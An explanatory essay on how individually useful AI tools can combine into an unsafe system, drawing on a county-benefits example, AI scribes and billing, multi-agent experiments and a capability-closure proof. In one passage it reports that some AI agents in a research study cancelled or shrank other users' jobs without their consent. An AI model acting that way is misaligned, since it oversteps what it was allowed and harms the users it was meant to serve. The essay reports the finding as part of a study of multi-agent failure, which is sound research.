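# Can an AI system be unsafe when every part of it is useful? Combined data collection, allocation and recommendation

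## The inference from useful parts to a safe whole

Hospitals, benefit offices and firms now often run several AI tools side by side. One tool sorts cases by urgency, another writes records, another recommends what to do next, and another analyses the results. Each usually has its own developer and has passed its own test. Once the tools share data, one tool's output becomes another's input, and together they collect information and shape decisions in ways that nobody considered when testing them. The usefulness of each tool therefore doesn't show that the joined system is safe, though it is easy to assume that it does.

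Combined systems like this already exist. In July 2026 Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, launched a team to help 20 to 30 of its most vulnerable homeless residents. Four predictive models estimate who will face involuntary hospitalisation, jail, homelessness or a fatal overdose within a year. The county combines their estimates into one rating, which it uses to list 100 people each month. A large language model (a program that generates text) then turns housing and health records into plain summaries for the staff who decide whom to enrol.

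Checks of a whole system are rarer than checks of its parts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that evaluations of individual systems might miss risks that emerge when a system interacts with its surroundings, and that audits of system safety are uncommon.

### The county service

In an invented example, a county service provides home care, rent support and other benefits to residents, and it has four AI tools.

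| Tool | Receives | Produces | Improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage score | The application form and the resident's contacts with the office over the past year | A number from 1 to 20 for urgency | Staff reach urgent cases sooner than when they worked in order of arrival |
| Notes assistant | A recording of the talk between caseworker and resident | A case note, and a compliance record of appointments kept and services taken up | Caseworkers spend less time typing |
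| Service recommender | The case note, the compliance record and a directory of local services | A short list of services to offer | Caseworkers find services they would have missed |
| Analytics dashboard | Records from the other three tools | Monthly counts of waiting times and take-up by district | Managers see where staff hours go unused |

Such tools already exist. Fairfax County, in Virginia, uses an AI program to turn case conversations into structured reports. Nava Labs' *Helping Goodwill case managers connect clients with tailored resource referrals* describes a recommender in which a case manager enters a client's needs and location and gets back a list of services, with a step-by-step plan for obtaining each. The same account shows why such tools tend to get connected. Staff disliked having to leave their usual system to use the recommender and then document separately what they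 had shared, so the developers are exploring ways to generate case notes automatically from the referrals, a sensible change that would connect two tools.

Irene Novak, a county resident, is 61, has a bad hip and looks after her brother. In March she applies to the county service for rent support. Her form and past contacts give her a triage score of 12, and a caseworker phones within the week. Irene explains that she missed two recent appointments because her bus route closed and she can't leave her brother for long. The notes assistant produces an accurate case note that includes this reason, and a compliance record that has two marks for non-attendance but no field for reasons. The recommender takes in both and ranks a budgeting class first, because residents with similar records have often taken it up. Irene doesn't go to the class, which meets across the county, and her record gains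 another mark.

The dashboard adds her marks to those of neighbours who lost the same bus. Managers see low take-up in the district and move some home-care hours to a district where residents use them.

By September Irene's hip is worse, and she applies for home care, for which she qualifies. The triage score treats past contacts as a sign of need, because people with more contacts in the developers' data more often turned out to need urgent help. Irene's older contacts have dropped out of the one-year window, and missed appointments don't count as contacts, so her score is now 10 instead of 12. The office gives visits to the people with the highest scores in each district first, and the lower score puts her 38th in the queue instead of 31st. Her district used to have 40 visits a month and now has 34, so she gets none. She would have had a visit if either her score or the number of visits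 had stayed the same.

### Components, losses and hazards

A component is one tool, model or procedure that someone can build, buy or check separately. The county service has four on the list above, but what counts as a component depends on how much an observer can see, as Neumann and Singh (2026) point out in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*. For example, a content-moderation service looks like a single part to an outside auditor, but its provider sees a model, filters and review queues. Similarly, the recommender is one component to the county's purchasing office and several to the company that sells it.

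A composed system consists of components joined so that the output of one affects another, together with the people and organisations that use them. The definition includes people because they make many of the connections between components. Managers, not software, moved the home-care hours out of Irene's district after looking at a dashboard.

A component is locally beneficial if it does better than the alternative for the people and purpose it was assessed for. All four tools meet this definition. For example, the notes assistant helps caseworkers produce records better than typing by hand does.

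A loss is an outcome that those affected by the system want to prevent, such as wrongful denial of care or a leak of what Irene said about her brother. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss under some conditions. The distinction comes from safety engineering. Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in *STPA Handbook* that it is practical because a loss may depend on things outside the designers' control, while a hazard is something they can act on. Engineers can control whether a nuclear plant releases radioactive material, but not the wind. In the county service, the hazard is that the office's records understate the need of a resident who qualifies for care. The office doesn't control how many people apply. In a month with few applicants, the hazard leads to no loss because everyone gets a visit, but in a crowded month Irene goes without.

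"Emergent effect" is harder to define. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) defines emergent behaviour as behaviour of the whole that arises from the interaction of its components and cannot be deduced from the single components. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) uses a less strict definition, under which a property is emergent when it has a compact description at the level of the whole and a needlessly complicated one at the level of the parts. Irene's missing visit would not meet the first definition, since anyone with all four specifications, a diagram of the connections and the September figures could work it out by hand. But nobody would find it by examining only the triage score or only the dashboard. The inference therefore has to account for emergent effects in the sense of effects of how components interact that examining each component alone does not reveal.

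A field for reasons in the compliance record might have shown managers a bus problem instead of a take-up problem. But suppose the office bought the notes assistant to prove to auditors that staff had offered appointments. The record was adequate for that purpose without the field. It became inadequate when other tools began to draw on it, and no test of the notes assistant against its own purpose would have caught the change.

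### Working as specified

None of the tools in Irene's case broke. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) defines a failure as the inability of a component to perform its intended function, and reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. It defines safety as the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. Unlike safety, reliability is therefore relative to a specification. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because they worked as designed.

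Like the brakes, the notes assistant met its specification, which required a mark for each missed appointment. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that when software leads to losses, it has usually done exactly what its developers intended, but that behaviour was unsafe in the system around it. Accidents have happened even when every component met its requirements.

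Unreliable behavior can also be safe. *Engineering a Safer World* gives the example of operators who prevent an accident by ignoring a prescribed procedure, which makes them unreliable by the letter of that procedure. Similarly, a caseworker who remembered Irene's hip and phoned her out of turn would break the county service's queue rules but prevent the loss. An office that measured only adherence to the queue would rate her lower for it.

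### The argument in three premises

Someone who defends the county service by defending its tools is relying on an argument of roughly this form:

1. Each component is beneficial.
2. The assessment of each component captured the effects that matter.
3. Benefit and safety survive combination.

Therefore the whole is safe.

A tool can do good on average and still cause losses to a few people, so "beneficial" does not mean "safe". This leaves a small gap in the argument even if its premises are true. To close it, premise 2 must mean that the assessors looked for losses as well as gains and found none that they could not accept. The argument is then valid, and different kinds of evidence bear on whether each premise is true.

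Premise 1 requires comparing a component with what people did before they had it, and some of these comparisons are strong. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 observations in which child-protection teams in one US county could consult a risk score for some reported families and not for others. Children in the group with the score had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injury, while the overall rate of investigation stayed the same. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports a second randomised evaluation, with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, in which access to a score reduced later maltreatment referrals. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, reports a trial in which 125 caseworkers answered hypothetical questions about benefits. It estimates that a chatbot's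 responses improved their accuracy by 40 percent on average. Premise 1 is therefore often true, and a critic of composed systems need not deny it.

Both offices in the child-protection trials benefited, but apparently in different ways. In Northampton County, foster placements and services rose for the children at highest predicted risk. In the county that Grimon and Mills studied, investigations and services for high-scoring children did not rise. Notes from the teams' discussions suggest that the score shifted their attention towards information it did not contain, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances. Because the trials tested a score as used by particular people, a third office that buys a similar score can't be sure of getting either result.

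Premise 2 is about what the assessors measured, and comparing their measures with a list of possible losses provides evidence for or against it. Fairfax County reports that in a pilot with 40 staff, its notes program cut the time spent entering case narratives by 51 percent, with 90 percent satisfaction and an 81 percent improvement in reported work-life balance. These are real gains for staff, but none of the figures measures what happened to a family because of a note. Research in 17 British local authorities by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, shows why this could matter. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) reports that social workers there valued the time AI transcription saved them, but had caught serious errors in its output, including false reports of suicidal ideation. Some spent a few minutes checking a transcript and others spent hours, a difference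 in care that would make the quick checkers look more successful if only typing time were measured.

Sometimes developers measure the wrong thing from the start. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, observe that developers typically optimise job recommenders for clicks, applications or hires rather than the welfare of job seekers. An assessment that is sound for one setting can also be uninformative about another. Kroll and colleagues recall that Boeing offered regulators a subsystem's record in a military tanker as sufficient evidence for using it in the 737 MAX-8. The new aircraft differed in ways that pilots were not told about, and fatal accidents followed.

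Premise 3 is the one that trials of single components cannot test, however good they are. Part of the evidence about it is logical. In *The fallacies of composition and division*, van Eemeren and Grootendorst argue that a property passes from parts to a whole only if it is absolute (not relative to some standard) and independent of how the parts fit together. A heap of green peas is green, but a football team of world-class players need not be a world-class team, because a team has to meet a different standard and the players have to suit one another. They say that "good" fails both conditions. They don't classify "safe", but Irene's case suggests that safety depends at least on how the parts fit together, because she would get her visit if the dashboard were disconnected from the managers' decisions, even with every tool unchanged.

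Leveson and Thomas list general conditions under which people can check the parts of a system separately and add up the results. The components must operate independently, behave the same alone as in the whole, have no feedback loops or other indirect interactions, and interact only in ways that can be examined pair by pair. The county service fails the independence condition once the recommender takes its input from the notes assistant. When the conditions aren't met, someone has to test or analyse the combined system.

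Allegheny County's published figures show the value and limits of good component testing. In a test of the data-driven list, 91 percent of the top 100 people went on to experience at least one of the predicted outcomes, compared with 48.4 percent of eligible homeless residents generally. In a test of the summaries, an automated judge flagged 1.12 percent of 5,000 summaries from one candidate model for changing the meaning of an event. These results help assess premises 1 and 2. To assess premise 3, one would also want to know how often a wrong summary about a person on the list changes whether that person gets a place.

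Doubting premise 3 does not show that a composed system is unsafe, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst draw two figures, each made of four triangles. One is a triangle and the other is a rectangle, so inferring the shape of the whole from the shape of its parts gives the right answer only for the first. Combination can also remove a danger. Sodium and chlorine are both poisonous, but together they make table salt. Grimon and Mills found a comparable emergent benefit in child protection, where teams with the score did better than teams without it and, by the researchers' estimates, probably better than using the score alone. The county service could be safe with the same four tools and the same scores if, say, a caseworker phoned everyone who fell just below the cut-off each month, which in September would have meant reaching Irene on the fourth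 call.

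## Beneficial to whom, and compared with what

In trials of child-protection scores and of a chatbot for caseworkers, people with the tool did better than people without it. This seems to support the first premise, but a claim that a tool is beneficial has to specify who benefits, compared with what, over what period, and how other people are assumed to respond once the tool is in use. For the county service, the full claim would be that the notes assistant saves caseworkers typing time, compared with writing by hand, over the weeks of a pilot, while the rest of the office carries on as before. That claim leaves out Irene Novak and the managers who later moved home-care hours because of the take-up figures.

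Claims of local benefit are often true when someone spells them out like this, but they are hard to add together because the beneficiaries differ. An office could list a benefit for each of its four tools even if none of those benefits went to the person who is 38th in the queue.

Changing any one of the four terms can change whether a tool counts as beneficial, even if the tool itself stays the same. AI note-writing in American medicine is a good example because so many of its effects show up in someone's bill.

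### From conversation to bill

An AI scribe listens to a conversation between clinician and patient and drafts the clinical note. Clinicians seem to find it a relief. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports that burnout among 263 clinicians in six health systems fell from 51.9 to 38.8 percent after 30 days. In a randomised trial, Lukac and colleagues gave 238 outpatient physicians one of two scribes or none, and both groups with a scribe reported a lower task load. The evidence that scribes save time is weaker. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review that includes the trial, pooled the studies and could not rule out that scribes save no time. The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) puts the saving at about two hours per physician per year.

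The note also determines what the clinic can charge. American insurers usually pay for an office visit by its level, on a scale that goes up to 5, and the note has to justify the level. Suppose a man sees his doctor about a painful knee, and she also reviews his blood pressure tablets and a recent kidney test. If she writes the note by hand at the end of the day, she records only the knee, whereas a scribe records all three. The fuller note can support level 4 instead of level 3, in which case the insurer pays more for the same care.

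The higher bill may well be correct. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, point out that busy clinicians often leave longstanding conditions out of their notes, so the fuller note could be the first accurate one. But the increase costs the payer the same amount whether or not it is correct.

The best evidence on the size of the effect comes from *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026), which compared 698 physicians at the University of California San Francisco who adopted an AI scribe with a control group of 867 who didn't. The study subtracted the change in non-adopters' billing from the change in adopters' billing over the same weeks, so that a general rise in billing wouldn't count as an effect of the scribe. Adopters billed 1.81 more relative value units a week (the units that American insurers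 use to price medical services) and had 0.80 more visits. At Medicare's 2025 rates, the extra units are worth $3,044 a year per physician. Insurers did not deny the adopters' claims more often.

UCSF reports the same results as increases of 5.8 percent in units and 2.8 percent in visits. Roughly half of the extra billing therefore came from more visits, which helps patients waiting for an appointment. The rest came from billing more per visit, and Holmgren and colleagues say they can't tell whether this reflects more care, more accurate codes or upcoding (billing for more than the patient's condition or care justifies). The physicians also chose whether to use a scribe, and the researchers work at the university whose health system bought the scribe.

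Case studies used to sell scribes give higher figures. The Peterson Health Technology Institute cites one, about the scribe Suki, in which a hospital system gained $1,004 per provider per month, about four times the San Francisco estimate.

Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* covers six large health systems that had announced their use of AI scribes. Trilliant sells advice to hospitals, insurers and drugmakers, so it has customers on both sides of the dispute. In all six systems, the share of established-patient visits coded at the two highest levels rose between 2018 and 2024, by 7 to 12 percentage points. But the analysis has no comparison group, most of the period came before scribes were common, and the rules for choosing a level changed in 2021. Trilliant had also found that the share of established-patient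 visits coded at level 4 rose from 38.5 to 45.0 percent in physicians' offices generally between 2018 and 2023. Much of the shift might therefore have happened without scribes.

### The insurers' figures

The most cited evidence that AI raises medical spending comes from the insurers who pay the bills. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers, and some of its members own the data company Blue Health Intelligence (BenefitsPRO, 2026). The company's analysts, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), examined claims for hospital stays from April 2022 to March 2025 in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*.

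Insurers mostly pay for a hospital stay by diagnosis group, and pay more if the hospital also lists complications or other illnesses. Wennberg and colleagues measured the share of stays each hospital billed as complex and separated the tenth of hospitals where that share had grown fastest from the rest. They then checked whether blood transfusions had increased along with one maternity care diagnosis, anaemia after heavy bleeding.

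| Hospitals | What the share measures | Spring 2022 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest-growing tenth | Stays billed as complex | 46.8% | 59.8% |
| All others | Stays billed as complex | 51.2% | 55.4% |
| Anaemia code up by more than 30% | Maternity stays with the anaemia code | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Anaemia code up by more than 30% | Maternity stays with a transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other maternity hospitals | Maternity stays with the anaemia code | 7.9% | 8.2% |
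| Other maternity hospitals | Maternity stays with a transfusion | 1.1% | 1.1% |

In the hospitals where the anaemia code spread fastest, there was about one extra transfusion for every twenty extra diagnoses. Shawn Stack of HFMA, an association for healthcare finance workers, objects in its *Payer study* (2026) that doctors often treat this anaemia with iron or observation, so the lack of a transfusion doesn't make the diagnosis false. These hospitals also started at about half the rate of the others, which would fit a history of leaving the diagnosis out. But catching up can't fully explain the rise, because they ended at 1.5 times the others' rate.

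An audit gives more direct evidence of wrong bills, though only for one hospital system, where the share of maternity stays with the code had risen from 2.9 to 23.5 percent in two years. A Blue Cross insurer reviewed maternity records there and found that fewer than a fifth of the cases it checked met the clinical criteria for the diagnosis. The insurer picked this system because it was extreme, and the insurer's own obstetrician took part in the review.

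None of this shows that AI is the cause. Wennberg and colleagues sorted hospitals by growth in complex billing, not by use of AI, and a group chosen for fast growth will show fast growth whatever the reason. They estimate that heavier coding accounts for about 20 percent of a 9 percent rise in inpatient costs per member between 2023 and 2024. They compared actual costs with what costs would have been if the share of complex stays had not changed, so the estimate also includes the extra cost of any patients who really were sicker. They also cite research that found hospital bills shifting towards higher severity from 2012 onwards, long before the current tools.

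The most widely repeated figure, $2.3 billion, comes from a Blue Cross Blue Shield Association press release, *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher...*, and doesn't appear in Wennberg and colleagues' analysis. The press release adds $663 million of inpatient spending to at least $1.67 billion of outpatient spending, but Wennberg and colleagues analysed only inpatient claims. The association says these sums "may be tied to" AI-enabled coding and gives no method. HFMA later reported that AI-enabled coding "drove" the $2.3 billion. Wennberg and colleagues also estimate that the anaemia code added $22 million to maternity spending over the three years they studied, whereas the association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* gives the same amount for a single year.

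That web page contains one comparison based on AI use. The association looked at hospitals that had publicly announced AI tools. At one of them, a complexity rating rose by 6.7 percent after the announcement, compared with 0.9 percent at other facilities in the state. A single hospital selected by the insurers is weak evidence, but the method is right, and applying it to every hospital with a known adoption date would be far more informative than the $2.3 billion figure.

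In September 2026 the association published another estimate of added costs for its member insurers, $942 million from 2023 to 2025. It tied about 70 percent of this to secondary diagnoses (Bot Mutiny, *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add...*, 2026). Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president of clinical affairs, acknowledged to reporters that some of the change might reflect correct coding, but she thought upcoding was more likely (Muoio, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*, 2026).

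The hospitals' trade body, the American Hospital Association, calls the accusation unsubstantiated in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) and offers other explanations: patients are older and have more chronic disease, simpler cases have moved out of hospital, and coding guidelines have changed. It adds that clinicians remain legally responsible for the codes. As evidence that patients are sicker, it cites a rise of about 5 percent in hospitals' case-mix index between 2019 and 2024. But that index averages the payment weights of the diagnosis groups that hospitals bill, so heavier coding would raise it even if patients were no sicker. The other explanations are plausible, but they would have to account for a few hospitals changing much faster than the rest.

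The Peterson Health Technology Institute, a nonprofit that evaluates health technology, is somewhat outside this quarrel. Its report draws on a closed workshop in January 2026 with leaders from hospitals, insurers, technology companies, investment firms and federal agencies. The report concludes that hospitals' use of AI is making bills larger and raising medical spending. Insurers at the workshop described an immediate rise when a hospital started using its AI tools. This testimony comes from people who see the bills, and it is more credible because opponents agree, but it isn't a measurement. Caroline Pearson, who directs the institute, told Axios, in *AI's unintended consequences* (2026), that good data for 2025 did not yet exist.

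### Automatic reductions

Insurers have acted before better data became available. Dai and colleagues describe how Cigna began in October 2025 to lower many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher one, and Aetna Better Health has run similar reviews. The American Hospital Association complains that such programmes often cut payments without anyone reading the medical record, and that insurers frequently reverse the cuts after a costly appeal. Some insurers have paused or withdrawn their policies after opposition from doctors and state regulators.

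A clinic that never bought a scribe can lose money at this stage. Its notes are no more detailed than before, but it now faces rules, and perhaps lower rates, that insurers designed for clinics that bill more. Federal data cited by the Peterson Health Technology Institute suggest that non-adopters are more often small, rural and independent. Patients may also pay more, through their share of a larger bill or a higher premium.

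Whether fuller notes benefit the insurer depends on the payment model. When the insurer pays for each visit, they cost it money. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers more for members with more recorded illnesses, so the same notes bring the insurer money at taxpayers' expense. The American Hospital Association accuses insurers of calling their members sick when the government is paying and healthy when a hospital sends the bill. The association has an obvious interest in making this accusation, but insurers do have a financial incentive to act this way.

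A similar exchange is under way over prior authorisation, the approval insurers require before some treatments. Hospitals use AI to write requests and appeals, and insurers use it to sort them. The Peterson Health Technology Institute cites estimates that each round costs an insurer $40 to $50 and a provider $20 to $30. Making rounds cheaper therefore saves money only if the number of rounds doesn't grow too much. Several people at the institute's workshop reported "bot wars" in which the number had grown. The institute found no evidence yet that the average cost per claim is lower once the price of the AI is included.

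### When gains cancel out

A small invented example shows how everyone can make a sensible purchase and end up poorer. Two clinics treat equally sick patients, and one insurer pays them both. Each clinic bills 100 units a month when its doctors write notes by hand, or 150 with a scribe that costs $10,000 a month. (A real scribe has a much smaller effect, but these numbers make the arithmetic easy.)

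At first the insurer pays $1,000 a unit. If both clinics buy the scribe, each receives $150,000 a month and keeps $140,000 after paying for the scribe, while the insurer's monthly spending rises from $200,000 to $300,000. The insurer then goes back to spending $200,000 a month and divides it between the clinics in proportion to the units they bill. The table shows what each clinic keeps under the new rule, in thousands of dollars.

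| | Clinic B writes by hand | Clinic B uses a scribe |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinic A writes by hand** | A keeps 100, B keeps 100 | A keeps 80, B keeps 110 |
| **Clinic A uses a scribe** | A keeps 110, B keeps 80 | A keeps 90, B keeps 90 |

Whatever B does, A keeps $10,000 more by using the scribe, and the same holds for B. So both use it and keep $90,000 each, although each would keep $100,000 if neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

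Someone assessing clinic A's scribe could correctly report a gain of $40,000 a month, a gain of $10,000 or a loss of $10,000. Until the insurer responds, the clinic earns $40,000 more than it used to. After that, it earns $10,000 more than it would if it gave up the scribe while clinic B kept one, but $10,000 less than it did before either clinic had a scribe. Readers can't tell from any one of these numbers whether the scribe is worth having unless the assessment also gives the baseline and period.

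The example leaves out the relief that scribes give clinicians. If each clinic values that relief at more than $10,000 a month, both are better off with scribes even after the insurer's response, and there is no dilemma. A free scribe would also remove the financial loss, and Dai and colleagues mention that one company already offers one. Real insurers also don't hold spending constant, so some of the cost passes to patients and employers. Nobody has yet measured all of these effects in one place to find out which is largest.

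### One agent each, or one for all

In the example, each clinic loses because the other pursues its own income. A group can also do badly when nobody is seeking an advantage. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested this in *Worse Together* with AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. They gave each of several people sharing a limited resource a separate agent, or had a single agent serve everyone. They used up to five current models in 77 scenarios across four settings, and usually ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario. The separate agents could message one another in one version but not in another.

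The table gives results for one model, Claude Opus 5, when separate agents could exchange messages.

| Setting | Measure | One agent for all | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share an overnight computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers share test machines before a release | Value of merged fixes, as a share of the best plan | 92% | 81% |
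| Urgent patients need places in a full clinic calendar | Patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |

The clinic figures are for scenarios in which each patient's details arrived over several calls. In those scenarios, the gap was much wider for GPT-5.6-sol, at 93 percent against 57, but it was only four points when every caller gave all the details at once. In the fourth setting, groups ordered food or booked trips, and one person had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

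Whether a component helped also varied with the setting. In the computing setting, the Opus 5 teams scored 7 percent with no communication and 30 percent with a message channel. In the clinic, where agents could already read shared patient notes, teams scored 81.0 percent without the channel and 69.5 percent with it. A developer who tested messaging only in the computing setting would have correctly found it beneficial there, but that result would not have carried over to the clinic.

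The failures had little to do with greed. When groups placed an order, the special request had nearly always reached the agent responsible, but in a third to a half of cases the agent had not yet read it. In the clinic, an agent on the Opus 5 team often had every relevant fact about an urgent patient, yet no agent made the booking. In the computing setting, many agents on large teams never acted, which looks like diffusion of responsibility. The GPT and Qwen agents also cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually had higher total scores, so the group gained at the expense of the affected users.

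The researchers wrote the scenarios to create competition for resources, so the results don't show how often separate agents do worse in ordinary use. They also compared only everyone sharing an agent with everyone having their own. They didn't test whether one person would gain by leaving a shared agent while the others stayed, as clinic A gains by buying a scribe. Anthropic's fellowship programme supported the work, and Lampinen works at Anthropic, which makes some of the models. Programs scored the main outcomes from logs, but a Claude model judged consent, and nobody checked its judgements against human ones.

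Some of the gaps closed with the separate agents still in place. For group orders, Paliskara and colleagues reran cases in which Opus 5 teams had failed. Rerunning them without changes succeeded in 45.5 percent of cases, and blocking the order until the agent had read its messages succeeded in 73.1 percent. In the clinic scenarios, they told every agent to insist on a same-day visit for urgent patients, to use information from other callers such as relatives, and to book before ending the call. The Opus 5 teams' success rate across all clinic scenarios rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, compared with 84.3 percent for the single agent.

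## When safety carries over from parts to whole

The teams of AI agents did better with the same models once researchers changed how the agents worked together. If people can improve a system by rearranging its parts, they can also make it worse that way, which is a problem for premise 3, that benefit and safety survive combination. Many safety engineers reject the premise. But computer scientists have found conditions under which something like it is true, and much of engineering depends on those conditions.

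### Accidents in which no part fails

In December 1999, NASA lost contact with Mars Polar Lander as it descended near the planet's south pole. The most likely cause was a false signal from its landing legs. Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground, and the software would shut down the descent engines when it received a touchdown signal. The legs unfolded while the lander was still high above the surface, and the movement made the sensors give a brief false signal, which the software stored. When the software began using the touchdown data at 40 metres, the stored signal caused it to shut down the engines, and the lander fell the rest of the way.

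The *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), from JPL, the NASA laboratory that ran the mission, found compelling evidence for this sequence. But the lander sent no data during its descent, so the review board could not rule out six other explanations, such as an unsurvivable landing site, according to SpaceNews' *TESTIMONY BEFORE THE HOUSE SCIENCE COMMITTEE*.

Experts disagree about whether any part failed. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, treat the loss as a case in which every part worked. The legs unfolded properly, and the software did what its engineers intended. Others on the project had told those engineers that the signal meant a landing. The testimony to Congress, by contrast, describes the software as "not properly implemented".

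The disagreement is about what counts as the specification. Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, reports that engineers knew about the false signals and required the software to ignore them, but the written requirement did not describe them. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001) adds that neither the software requirements nor the test plans called for a check that brief false signals would do no harm. The software therefore went against the project's intentions but could have passed every test the plans required. A full test of the legs and software together might have caught the problem. Engineers ran a leg deployment test but didn't repeat it in full after correcting some wiring.

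Dulac and colleagues conclude that safety is a property of the whole system. An engineer can examine a valve and estimate how reliably it opens, but can't tell from the valve alone whether the plant is safe. A valve that is harmless in one plant may be dangerous in another.

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. Tight coupling means a change in one part quickly changes others, leaving operators little time to respond. The county service is complex in Perrow's sense but not very tightly coupled. Six months passed between Irene's application in March and her lost visit in September, and at any point someone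 could have asked why so many people in one district were missing appointments.

Perrow thought that nobody should build such systems if an accident would be catastrophic. He thought extra safety devices would not help much because each one adds complexity. In 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium installed as a safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac and colleagues accept this point about added devices but reject Perrow's conclusion, because engineers can also make systems simpler. Air traffic controllers each handle a separate sector of the sky, and they keep aircraft far enough apart to have time to correct a mistake. Dulac and colleagues also fault Perrow for assuming that accidents begin with a failed part.

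Kroll and colleagues apply the systems view to AI. A model's scores for accuracy, fairness or alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people want from it) describe one component of a system. They argue that responsible design requires good scores, but that good scores don't show the system is safe, even when a single large model performs most of its functions.

They also criticise engineers who multiply the small failure probabilities of separate parts and then ignore the tiny result. The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose Irene falls below 34th in the queue one month in ten, and her district has only 34 visits one month in ten. Multiplying gives one month in a hundred for both. But the closed bus route contributed to both. If a shared cause always produced them together, Irene would go without a visit one month in ten.

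### Two safe sets with an unsafe union

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a small mathematical model of how safe parts can form an unsafe whole. The model represents a system as a set of capabilities (things the system can do) and a list of rules. Each rule produces its outputs only when all its inputs are present. In a travel-booking system, for example, flight search, hotel search and the customer's profile together make it possible to find the best price.

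The closure of a set A, written cl(A), is the smallest set that contains A and the outputs of every rule whose inputs it contains. It can be computed by starting with A and repeatedly adding the outputs of every rule whose inputs are present, until nothing new appears. The designer also lists some forbidden capabilities, and a set is safe if its closure contains none of them.

The proof that two safe sets can have an unsafe union needs only three capabilities, u1, u2 and f, and one rule. The rule produces f, the only forbidden capability, from u1 and u2 together.

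- The set {u1} is safe. The rule can't fire without u2, so cl({u1}) = {u1}.
- The set {u2} is safe for the same reason.
- The union {u1, u2} is unsafe. The rule fires, so cl({u1, u2}) = {u1, u2, f}.

The rule in this proof is a conjunctive dependency, meaning that its result needs several capabilities at once. Without such rules, premise 3 holds in the model. If every rule has a single input, any forbidden capability traces back, rule by rule, to a single starting capability. That starting capability came from one of the two sets, so that set was unsafe by itself.

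The county service does have conjunctive dependencies. Take Irene's history, the closed bus route and the other applicants as given, and use letters for three features of the office:

- **t**: the triage score leaves out missed appointments and any contact more than a year old.
- **n**: the notes assistant records missed appointments without reasons.
- **m**: managers move home-care hours according to the dashboard's take-up counts.

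The first rule is that feature t puts Irene 38th in the queue instead of 31st. The second is that features n and m together cut her district's visits from 40 to 34. The third is that 38th place and 34 visits together produce the forbidden result, a qualifying resident without care.

| Features present | Irene's place | Visits in her district | Does she get one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 38th | 40 | Yes |
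| t and n | 38th | 40 | Yes |
| t and m | 38th | 40 | Yes |
| n and m | 31st | 34 | Yes |
| t, n and m | 38th | 34 | No |

Someone who tested each feature alone and then every pair would find nothing wrong. Spera calls a set like {t, n, m} a minimal unsafe set, because removing any one member makes it safe. The county could therefore prevent this loss by changing any one of the three. The easiest to change might well be the missing field for reasons.

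Spera analysed 900 multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks for AI agents and found that 42.6 percent had conjunctive dependencies, meaning that at least one step needed several others at once. The share was 47.4 percent in ToolBench and 36.5 percent in TaskBench. TaskBench already had labels for these dependencies, while Spera used an automatic rule to identify them in ToolBench. Two people labelled a tenth of the ToolBench sample by hand and largely agreed with each other, but their agreement doesn't show how often the rule was right. Spera plans to repeat the analysis on two more benchmarks.

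Most of these dependencies are presumably harmless. For example, a travel itinerary needs both a flight booking and a hotel booking. So although the 42.6 percent figure suggests that the structure in the proof is common, it doesn't measure how often combined tools are dangerous.

### A model without safeguards

Spera concedes that the mathematics is not new. Logicians described the same structure in the 1970s, and security experts have studied for decades how an attacker can combine permissions that are harmless separately. Spera claims that the new part is applying it to AI systems built from separate capabilities. Spera works at Minerva CQ, a customer-service AI company, and a provisional patent covers the methods, so there is also a commercial interest in the work.

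Some of the later theorems are wrong. One incorrectly states that a new capability never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. In the three-capability example, adding u2 to the empty set adds only u2, while adding it to {u1} adds both u2 and f. Another theorem incorrectly classes checking whether a set is minimally unsafe as computationally hard. The check only requires computing the closure of the whole set and then computing it again with each member left out in turn, which is fast because Spera gives a fast algorithm for computing closures. Neither mistake affects the proof about unions.

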